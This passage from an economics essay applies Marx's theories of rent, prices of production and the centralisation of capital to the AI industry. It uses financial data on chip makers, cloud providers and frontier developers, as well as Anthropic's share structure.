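Marx had another theory of above-average returns, which may seem the obvious one to apply to AI because it concerns a barrier around a whole industry. He noticed that even the worst farmland commands a rent, although it has no advantage in fertility. He called this **absolute rent** and explained it in chapter 45, also available on the Marxists Internet Archive.

Marx assumes that farming has a lower composition than other industries, 75*c* + 25*v* against 85*c* + 15*v*. With a rate of surplus value of 100%, the farm product has a value of 125 and the industrial product 115. If capital could move freely, both would sell at 120. But landowners will not let anyone farm new land without paying rent, which limits the flow of capital into farming and lets the farm product sell for as much as 125. At that price, the industrial product sells for 115, and the industrial capitalist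 and the farmer each earn a profit of 15. The landowner takes the other 10 of the surplus value that farm workers produced.

This only works because farming is labour-heavy. Marx says that absolute rent would disappear if farming's composition rose to the average or above. For a capital-heavy industry, the same barrier would lower profit. If the 95*c* + 5*v* industry used up all its capital every year, its product would be worth 105 and its price of production would be 122. A barrier that stopped it from sharing in the common pool of surplus value would leave it with a profit of 5 instead of 22.

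A cloud company that owns its chips almost certainly has an above-average composition, so absolute rent cannot explain its high returns. The case is less clear for a developer that rents its chips, because the ratios of compute to pay in the last section, from 2.7 to 3.8, are high but not extreme. Its profits could be absolute rent only if its composition were lower than that of the economy as a whole, which seems unlikely given how much it spends on compute.

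### The transformation problem

Marx's calculation of prices of production has a gap because it converts what each industry sells from value to price, but counts what it buys at value. Marx saw this and warned that treating price and value as the same could always lead to an error, but wrote that his analysis did not need to go into it more closely. Economists have argued about this "transformation problem" ever since.

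In 1907, the economist and statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published a correction in German that changes the prices of inputs and outputs together. It appeared in English as *On the Correction of Marx's Fundamental Theoretical Construction* (Bortkiewicz, 1949). In a small example economy, one industry makes machines and another makes bread. Both industries use up machines, and workers and owners live on bread. Each year the economy exactly replaces what it uses.

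| | *c* | *v* | *s* | Value | Marx's price | Marx's profit | Corrected price | Corrected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 129.4 | 29.4 | 150 | 30 |
| Bread | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 90.6 | 20.6 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 50 | 50 | 220 | 220 | 50 | 250 | 50 |

Marx's method gives a general rate of profit of 50/170, or 29.4%. But at his prices machines cost about 8% more than their value and bread 9% less, so neither industry's costs are what he assumed. If bread sells at its value, the prices are consistent only when machines sell at 1.25 times theirs. The machine makers then pay 80 × 1.25 + 20 = 120 and sell their output for 150, while the bakers pay 50 + 30 = 80 and sell theirs for 100, so both earn 25%.

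Marx claimed that total price equals total value and that total profit equals total surplus value. In the corrected version, profit is still 50, but total price is 250 instead of 220. Cutting all prices by 12% brings the total back to 220 but lowers profit to 44. In general, only one of his two equalities can hold.

Ian Steedman, in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977), went further and argued that labour values are unnecessary. If a machine and a loaf are each the amount of that good with a value of 1, one industry turns 80 machines and 20 loaves of wages into 120 machines, and the other turns 40 machines and 30 loaves of wages into 100 loaves. The corrected prices can be calculated from these quantities without using surplus value. Duménil and Foley, in *The Marxian Transformation Problem* (2008), describe critics of this kind as seeing the labour theory as an unnecessary step in finding prices.

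Kliman (2013), in *Reclaiming Marx's Capital*, defends Marx by rejecting the requirement that inputs and outputs have the same prices. A firm buys its machines before it sells its product, so later price changes do not change what it paid. On this reading, Marx's profit rate of 29.4% is correct for the first year, and the new prices he calculates become the second year's costs. If methods and real wages stay the same, the rate rises to about 31% in the second year and then gradually falls towards 25%. Both of Marx's equalities hold every year, as long as the value of the product includes machines at the price the firm paid for them. Critics dispute the approach, and *The temporal single-system interpretation* charges it with "underdetermination and inconsistency".

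Duménil and Foley's own answer, often called the "new interpretation", is to compare the year's new labour with the price of the *net* product, meaning output minus the means of production used up. In the example, the net product sells for 250 − 150 = 100, and workers add 100 of new value. Duménil and Foley measure the value of labour power by the share of this new value that money wages can buy, which is 50, leaving 50 as profit. If all prices fall by 12%, the net product sells for 88, and wages and profits are 44 each, still half of the total.

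Duménil and Foley point out that these relations hold for any set of prices. That protects Marx from the charge of contradiction, but the relations therefore cannot predict how much each industry will earn.

In *M – C – M' and the End of the "Transformation Problem"*, Moseley lists six other readings that he has examined, then defends his own.

### Without labour values

None of this affects the answer about composition. By both Marx's method and Bortkiewicz's, the machine makers earn the same rate of profit as the bakers, although their *k* at values is 4 and the bakers' is 1⅓. A reader who rejects labour values can start from the idea that investors move their money to wherever it earns most. Marx pointed out that his price of production was what Adam Smith had called natural price, and Smith explained it without Marx's theory of surplus value. The account of innovators' profits still holds,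 because it depends only on one firm having lower costs than others. Differential rent and monopoly price also still describe how a scarce resource or a lack of competitors can raise profits.

Without the labour theory of value, the claim that capital-heavy industries receive surplus value from labour-heavy ones fails, because it compares profits with amounts of labour. Marx's version of absolute rent also fails, as does the idea that total profit is a fixed pool. If a monopolist sells an AI model that makes other companies more productive, their profits can rise along with the monopolist's, though they would probably rise more if the model were cheaper.

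Most economists would also add an allowance for risk, because investors want a higher expected return when they might lose everything. This makes the returns of successful firms hard to interpret. Suppose ten AI developers each invest $1 billion, eight lose all of it, and the other two end the year with $6.1 billion each. The two survivors each made a 510% profit, but the ten investments together returned 22%, the same as the general rate in Marx's table.

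## Who earns the profits in the AI supply chain?

So far, most of the profits have gone to companies other than those with the most equipment. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips but pays other companies to make them, earned about 62 cents of operating profit in a year for every dollar of assets it held. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, earned about 2 cents in 2024. If a high organic composition brought high returns by itself, CoreWeave would have earned the higher return.

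Several other businesses stand between the chip designer and the user. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside them. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) buy the finished equipment and rent out computing power, as CoreWeave does on a smaller scale. The frontier developers mostly rent their computing power.

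### Equipment, margins and returns

The table uses fixed assets per employee as a stand-in for organic composition. Fixed assets are buildings, machines and other equipment, valued after depreciation. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the product. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research, but before interest and tax.

| Company | Period | Fixed assets ÷ yearly revenue | Fixed assets per employee ($m) | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating profit ÷ total assets |
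|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chip design) | Year to July 2026 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| TSMC (chip manufacture) | 2024 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 56% | 46% | 20% |
| TSMC | July–September 2026 | – | – | 66% | 59% | – |
| Intel (chip design and manufacture) | 2024 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 33% | −22% | −6% |
| Micron (memory) | Year to August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 40% | 26% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 69% | 46% | 21% |
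| Alphabet | 2024 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 58% | 32% | 25% |
| Amazon | 2024 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 49% | 11% | 11% |
| CoreWeave (compute rental) | 2024 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 74% | 17% | 2% |
| Anthropic (developer) | January–September 2026 | – | – | – | −4% | negative |
| OpenAI (developer) | 2025 | – | – | – | −160% | negative |

The Nvidia row combines the half-year accounts that Nvidia (2026) filed in August with the company's results for the previous two quarters. The 2024 and 2025 figures for the manufacturers and cloud companies come from their annual reports, and the two developers' figures are those discussed earlier.

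Total assets include cash and shares in other companies, so the last column is a conservative estimate of the return on capital. Nvidia's shareholders and lenders had about $262 billion in the company in July 2026. Subtracting the company's cash, bonds and stakes in other businesses leaves about $112 billion, on which Nvidia earned 177% in a year.

The dates differ and the industry is growing fast, but the gap between Nvidia and CoreWeave isn't due to the later date. Nvidia's return on total assets was already 73% in the year to January 2025.

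CoreWeave had about 40 times as much equipment per employee as Nvidia. Their gross margins were nearly the same, but only because CoreWeave's leaves out most of the wear on its chips. CoreWeave's operating margin, which includes that wear, was lower. Across the eight companies with complete data, the rank correlation between equipment per employee and return is about −0.4, where −1 would mean that more equipment always went with a lower return. With so few companies, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

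Marx predicted roughly this lack of relationship between organic composition and returns, but he also expected competition to bring returns closer together. Returns here range from −6% to 62%, far from a general rate of profit.

Nvidia's organic composition is also not as low as its lack of factories suggests. Marx counted materials as constant capital, and Nvidia buys a great deal of finished silicon and memory. In the first half of its financial year, its cost of revenue was $44.5 billion, and it spent $16.0 billion on research, sales and administration. If wages made up all of the $16.0 billion and none of the cost of revenue, *c*/*v* would be 2.8, about the same as Anthropic's. Yet over roughly the same months, Nvidia made a 66% operating margin and Anthropic made a small loss.

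### Nvidia's lead

Nvidia's temporary technical lead explains its profits better than any feature of its capital. In that half-year, Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development and $4.4 billion, about 2.5% of revenue, on equipment and intangible assets. Customers pay well above the cost of production because they find rival chips and their software less useful.

Nvidia has kept its lead. It reported a gross margin of 73.0% on revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, and 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Ordinarily, competitors would enter and undercut a company whose sales nearly tripled at that margin.

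Google already has its own alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, the TPU, which it designs with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Three direct customers provided 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, and buyers that large have the money and the motive to develop alternatives.

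Nvidia expects a gross margin of only 71–72% in the current quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Rising costs have also led it to revise its pricing for the next financial year (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). If its suppliers are charging more, some of the surplus profit is going to them rather than to Nvidia's customers.

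Nvidia may also be using its lead to tie up supplies and manufacturing capacity that competitors need. Its commitments to buy them rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. According to the July accounts, these commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the agreements, so they are not the same as capital already spent. But a competitor with a better chip would still need manufacturing capacity, much of which Nvidia has booked.

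### TSMC and the memory makers

TSMC combines heavy capital spending with high margins. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $13.84 billion on factories and equipment (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, Wallstreetcn), or 30% of its $46.72 billion revenue (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). That share is about twelve times Nvidia's. TSMC still kept 59% of its revenue as operating profit, and its operating profit for the quarter was about two-thirds of its total for 2024.

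Chip manufacturing is the best case for a link between organic composition and profit, but Intel counts against it. At the end of 2024 Intel had about $108 billion of fixed assets and TSMC about $99 billion. Intel made an operating loss of $11.7 billion that year, after large write-downs, while TSMC made an operating profit of about $41 billion. Both companies had paid for factories, but TSMC also had the better manufacturing process and the customers.

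The explanation that a bottleneck blocks entry fits TSMC best. A newcomer would need the money and the technical expertise, and then several years to build. TSMC expects to spend $64 billion on new capacity in 2026 alone, and it is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, when four or five would be normal. Capital on this scale keeps out firms that might compete away TSMC's high return, but it doesn't generate that return. Marx made a similar point about expensive equipment keeping out small capitals. Staying ahead is expensive even for TSMC. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes a fall in gross margin from the previous quarter to growing output from the company's newest process.

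Memory makers have similar factories but much less stable profits. SK Hynix had an operating margin of −24% in 2023 and 49% in 2025. Its organic composition can't have changed enough in two years to account for that, but demand did. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which few companies can make. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Part of that rise probably comes from designers putting more memory on each chip, and part from higher prices.

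Memory makers are also at a bottleneck, but probably a shorter-lived one, because there are at least three established producers and each can add capacity while prices are high. They made losses in 2023, after they had all expanded and demand fell.

### Cloud companies, landlords and developers

The large cloud companies are harder to classify because they have so many other businesses. Alphabet's profits come mostly from advertising, Microsoft's come partly from office software, and Amazon's shops and warehouses keep its overall margin low. Amazon's cloud division alone had an operating margin of 37% in 2024. Some of that margin comes from scale and from established customers who would find it expensive to move their data.

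The AI spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is too recent to have earned a settled return. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, so profits look healthy while spending is rising, and the remaining cost reduces profits later. The companies seem most likely to earn an ordinary return on a large amount of AI capital, though their older businesses may go on earning more.

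CoreWeave fits that explanation more clearly, and in 2024 it earned less than even an ordinary return. Its interest bill of $361 million exceeded its operating profit of $324 million, which is close to Marx's account of railways that pay their investors only interest. The 2% return understates what the business could earn when mature, because CoreWeave bought $8.7 billion of equipment that year and some of it had hardly begun to earn rent. Rents on older chips have since risen, which helps any owner whose contracts come up for renewal.

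A data centre's landlord will struggle to match a chip designer's return. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. If $25 billion of the $38 billion goes to Nvidia, the company makes about $16 billion of operating profit on delivery at its current margin.

If the chips last five years and everything else lasts twenty, the landlord's depreciation is about $5.7 billion a year, and running costs bring the total to $6.6 billion. To earn 10% a year on its $38 billion investment, it must charge about $10.4 billion a year, of which $3.8 billion is profit. At that rate, the landlord needs more than four years of the chips' five-year life to earn as much profit as Nvidia made on delivery.

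The landlord also bears more risk. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Rival landlords can buy the same chips. Access to electricity may protect some sites, as Marx's waterfall protects its owner, but that advantage comes from the site, not the chips.

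Frontier developers have a technical lead but have made no operating profit so far this year. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Much of that money went to landlords, chip designers and staff, and both developers are also paying to train their next models. But Anthropic's loss for the first nine months was small relative to its revenue, so it could soon turn a profit.

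### Objections to the test

A few years is a short time to test a long-run tendency, and Nvidia's present return may look like a brief anomaly in twenty years. Investors already seem to doubt that it will last. Tangermann (2026) reported on November 20, in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, that Nvidia's shares had fallen 40% in a month.

This is a good objection to using the table against Marx's theory of equalisation, and the table can't resolve it. But Intel and CoreWeave are already evidence against the simpler idea that heavy spending on equipment brings high returns, whatever happens to Nvidia later. Share prices also reflect expected profits, while the table shows profits already reported.

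Nvidia, with roughly 42,000 employees, made $4.7 million in operating profit per employee. A Marxist could argue that operating profit isn't surplus value, and that most of this profit must come from workers elsewhere. That would change the explanation for the profit, but Nvidia would still receive it.

Accounting distorts the figures in other ways. Nvidia writes off its research at once, so none of its chip designs count as capital. If past research worth $50 billion were still in use, adding it to the $112 billion invested in the business would cut the return from 177% to 122%. Net profit would be a worse guide than operating profit, because it includes $23.7 billion of gains on shares in the first half of the year, a fifth of the total. American regulators have also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*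 describes as at an early stage, with no established focus. If Nvidia had to restate its revenue, the table would need revising.

The most serious objection is that Nvidia may be funding some of its own sales. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*), and it holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When a developer spends Nvidia's cash on Nvidia's chips, directly or through a landlord, Nvidia's sales rise without any new money entering the chain.

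Nvidia's revenue over those nine months was $293.6 billion and its operating profit was $194.8 billion. Under the deliberately harsh assumption that every dollar it invested came back as a chip order, subtracting the full $58.1 billion from both figures lowers its operating margin from 66% to 58%. That is still higher than any other company's margin in the table except TSMC's in its latest quarter, so circular investment alone can't account for Nvidia's profits.

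The calculation leaves out other kinds of support, however. Nvidia gives some customers up to a year to pay, and the amount customers owed it rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in six months. It has also promised to rent computing power from some of the companies that buy its chips to rent out, if they can't find better-paying customers. Its credit guarantees have reached $118 billion. The largest, capped at $105 billion, helps a customer borrow by covering leases for an OpenAI affiliate at a site in Ohio. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia's equipment.

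Nvidia hasn't paid out most of this money, and may never have to. But if developers' revenues disappoint, it could lose sales, the value of its stakes and the guaranteed sums at the same time. James Kisner, an analyst Osmonbekov interviewed, called the company "double exposed" because of the first two alone. Part of Nvidia's present profit is therefore compensation for the risk of losses that haven't yet happened, much like the returns of the surviving developers in the earlier example.

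Cloud companies have similar ties to the AI companies they supply. Microsoft is a supplier, customer and investor of OpenAI. Together with SoftBank, another investor, it provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic shares, and offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. These stakes make it harder to say which link in the supply chain earns the profit. If Anthropic becomes very profitable, Amazon will gain as a shareholder even if it earns only an ordinary return from renting out computing power.

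## What did Marx think concentrates capital, and does it describe AI?

Marx expected capital to gather into fewer and larger firms, mainly because of the advantages of size and the growth of credit. The organic composition of capital was a lesser reason. His account of credit describes frontier AI well. His claim that large firms beat small ones fits less well, because Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, yet investors valued Anthropic more highly within months.

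### Concentration and centralisation

In section 2 of chapter 25 of *Capital*'s first volume, Marx separates two processes. **Concentration** is the growth of each capital as its owner reinvests profit. It can go no faster than total wealth grows, and new firms keep appearing beside the old ones, partly because capitalist families divide their property among heirs. **Centralisation** is the joining of existing capitals through takeovers or mergers. It requires no growth because it only changes who holds the capital.

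Suppose an industry has ten firms with $10 billion each. If each makes a 10% profit and reinvests it, a year later each has $11 billion and still a tenth of the industry's capital. If two of them merge, the new firm has a fifth, though the total hasn't changed. Reinvestment makes firms bigger, but it doesn't by itself reduce their number.

Marx names competition and credit as the two most powerful levers of centralisation. Firms compete by cutting prices, low prices require high productivity, and productivity depends on scale, so "the larger capitals beat the smaller". The minimum capital a firm needs to operate normally also rises over time, so small capitalists crowd into trades that large-scale industry hasn't yet taken over, and many of them go under.

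Credit gathers scattered savings and puts them in the hands of a few businesses. Joint-stock companies do the same by selling shares. Marx's example is the railways, which no individual could have built out of reinvested profits, but which joint-stock companies built "in the twinkling of an eye".

Marx described all this as a "brief hint at a few facts" and wrote that he could not develop the laws of centralisation there. His theory therefore predicts centralisation, but not how fast it will happen or how many firms should be left at a given date.

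### How composition enters the argument

A firm's total capital equals its wage bill multiplied by 1 + *k*, where *k* is the organic composition of capital. If the smallest workable firm in an industry needs $100 million for wages, it needs $400 million in total when *k* is 3 and $1 billion when *k* is 9. A rising composition can therefore raise the minimum capital and shut smaller firms out.

A higher *k* doesn't have to raise the minimum capital a firm needs. If the new equipment also cuts the smallest workable wage bill to $40 million, the minimum is still $400 million at a *k* of 9. A high *k* also doesn't show that a firm is large. A haulier who spends $140,000 a year on fuel, repairs and wear, and pays one driver $50,000, has a *k* of 2.8, the same as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but nobody expects five companies to take over road haulage because of it.

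Reinvestment, credit and mergers can all enlarge firms without any change in *k*. Marx also thought that centralisation raises the ratio of machinery to labour, because merged firms can re-equip faster. A high composition in a concentrated industry may therefore be a result of centralisation.

In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx also links concentration to the falling rate of profit. He argues that a fall in the general rate ruins small capitalists first and discourages people from founding new firms. He adds that centralisation would soon bring capitalism down if other tendencies did not have "a continuous decentralising effect". This link matters only if the general rate actually falls.

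### Reinvestment and outside money

Reinvestment fits the big cloud and advertising companies better than the developers. According to Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These companies had large profits from older businesses to put into data centres.

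Marx thought that a capital's size could matter more than its rate of profit in determining how much it accumulates. A capital of 1,000 that earns 10% has 100 to reinvest, while a capital of 100 that earns 20% has only 20. But the smaller capital still grows faster in proportion, and if both reinvest everything, its share of their combined capital rises from 9.1% to 9.8%. The AI giants' huge budgets therefore show that they are growing, but not that their share is.

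Developers mostly use other people's money, which is very close to what Marx wrote about railways. Rijo reports that Anthropic's only quarterly operating profit so far this year was $974 million, in the second quarter. At that rate it would need about 21 years to earn the $81.3 billion it raised in its November share listing, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). (Existing shareholders may have received part of that sum, since the offering included some of their shares.) SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, set the previous record of $75 billion in June. OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

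Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised before its listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The money seems to serve mainly as a reserve that makes suppliers and lenders willing to trust Anthropic's promises. Marx noticed something similar among merchants, whose own capital had become "purely a basis for the superstructure of credit".

### Scale and the cost of entry

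Large developers should be able to undersell small ones, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training and $2 to serve each unit of use. The one that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $3 per unit, and the one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $7.

Size, or at least the ability to commit to long contracts, also helps a firm buy compute cheaply. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term agreements, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year ones. If longer contracts had made that compute 25% cheaper, the quarter's operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $680 million. Anthropic is one of the biggest buyers in the world, and a smaller firm that can't commit for years would have to pay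 the higher price for all its compute.

Yet the larger capital didn't win the most important contest so far. In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the middle of 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (PitchBook, 2026), more than the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money in March. A valuation is a guess about future profits, but Anthropic's revenue had also grown much faster. A better product for programmers and businesses seems to have outweighed a smaller budget.

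xAI's fate fits Marx better. xAI had the least compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has since rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor. Marx wrote that the losers' capital partly passes to the winners and partly disappears, whereas SpaceX still owns the data centre and collects rent on it.

The minimum capital for frontier work has risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times its 2025 total.

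But the leaders spend more than the minimum. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which a newcomer with few customers wouldn't need. If the split was the same in 2026, matching OpenAI's research would take about $25 billion a year. Developing a model somewhat behind the frontier costs much less, and open-weight developers have done it.

Contracts for future compute may be a higher barrier than this year's spending. Anthropic's commitments rose from $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure. Some of the commitments are firm, and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) lists the minimum sums that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves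 the capacity idle. Others carry conditions or a right to terminate, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives their amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists further payments outside the total.

| Anthropic's compute and other commitments | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Total on November 10, 2026 | 900.9 |
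| Due in the year to September 2027 | 70.7 |
| Due before the end of 2030 | 451.6 |
| Due from 2031, nearly all of it by 2045 | about 449 |
| Owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, used or not | at least 276.2 |
| Conditional or open to termination (November 2 filing) | 213.8 |
| Further compute payments outside the total (November 2 filing) | 150–175 |

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion, less than its commitments for the coming year alone. The company can pay them only if it keeps growing or spends its reserves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short.

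These commitments aren't capital in Marx's sense, because Anthropic hasn't advanced the money. The suppliers must advance it to build the data centres. A rival can enter the industry without $900 billion, but it needs suppliers who believe it will be able to pay, and capacity that Anthropic and others haven't already reserved.

### Credit

In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of spending on American infrastructure while its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. The vehicle mentioned earlier, which leases Google's chips to Anthropic, owes $34.5 billion of it. Anthropic's rent over five years repays the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

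The vehicle's debt comes in three parts, and Broadcom's guarantee applies to two of them.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the A2 lenders had demanded 8.5%, the interest would have cost up to $660 million more a year. That is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because B lenders are also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which will run the centres, stops paying rent.

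Suppliers also lend to Anthropic directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom will accept notes for some of the chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

This is the "enormous social mechanism" for centralising capital that Marx described, but he thought credit mainly helped stronger firms, whereas here it helped a company with modest revenue challenge OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit frontier developers in the near term. This conclusion rests on a single company whose revenue was multiplying, so it may not hold for a weaker one.

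Access to credit still depends on a few large firms. Google and Broadcom choose whose debts to support, and they profit when a developer uses their chips. Google also competes with Anthropic through its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

Outright mergers have played a smaller part in AI. Engels added a note to the third volume of *Capital* about the United Alkali Trust, which combined more than thirty British chemical plants. The owners exchanged their businesses for about £5 million in shares, and the public invested another £1 million. Among frontier developers, only SpaceX's takeover of xAI has been on that scale. Suppliers have bought minority stakes instead, and Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps Amazon's holding at 12%.

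New firms have also split off from old ones, as Marx said they would, though not through inheritance. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI.

### Who uses the world's AI compute?

Five developers used a large minority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's compute in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference estimate of all the AI compute then in operation.

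| Developer | Compute (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38% |

Total operating compute is uncertain because nobody knows how long chips take to go into service after they are sold. The five had 51% of it if it was only 12 million H100s, and 31% if all 20 million chips sold were running. Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half.

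Ownership of AI compute was more concentrated than its use. Google owned about a quarter of the total, more than twice the share that OpenAI used, and Meta owned about a tenth. But Google rented much of its compute to others, and Google and Meta both used a great deal for tasks such as recommending videos and advertisements.

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

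That is centralisation in Marx's sense, because the two would be taking a growing share of the existing supply as well as part of the new supply. It can't go on indefinitely, because once they use nearly everything, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require spending on data centres and chips to more than double annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calls the example naive, and two years of data are weak evidence of a trend.

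Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the gap between the two leaders is closing. Compute may be concentrating among a few developers without any one of them becoming dominant.

### Control without returns

Marx argues in chapter 27 of *Capital Vol. III Part V* that joint-stock companies split the capitalist's role in two. The person who runs the business becomes "a mere manager" of other people's capital, paid a wage for skilled work. The owners receive the whole profit just for supplying money. Marx saw this as a step towards social ownership, but thought that under capitalism it would give a few people control over property they didn't own.

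Anthropic divides control from returns more sharply than that. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
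| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

The founders' single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders combined on general matters, and it will never pay a dividend. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the directors. Mowshowitz thinks the rules let the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them, and he expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay.

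The founders do have a stake in Anthropic's profits through their other shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a person close to the company who said Amodei holds about 2%, and the other six founders hold roughly the same. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), each stake is worth about $30 billion, far more than the wage Marx's manager earns.

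Suppose Anthropic paid out $10 billion in dividends. The founders would receive about $1.4 billion, and thousands of other investors, including funds that hold ordinary people's savings, would share the rest. But the founders would decide most shareholder votes. Returns can therefore spread widely while control stays with seven people, so we can't infer who will direct AI from a forecast of who will earn its profits.

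Control may also matter less than it seems. Marx thought that competition forces owners to expand "under penalty of ruin", whatever they would prefer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its work affects against those of shareholders. But Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that it will lose to rivals unless its models can help improve their successors. If so, the founders' votes let them choose only among strategies that keep the company competitive.

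### Marxist explanations of the boom

The chapters discussed so far explain why firms grow large, but not why so much money went into AI when it did. Later Marxists offer two main explanations.

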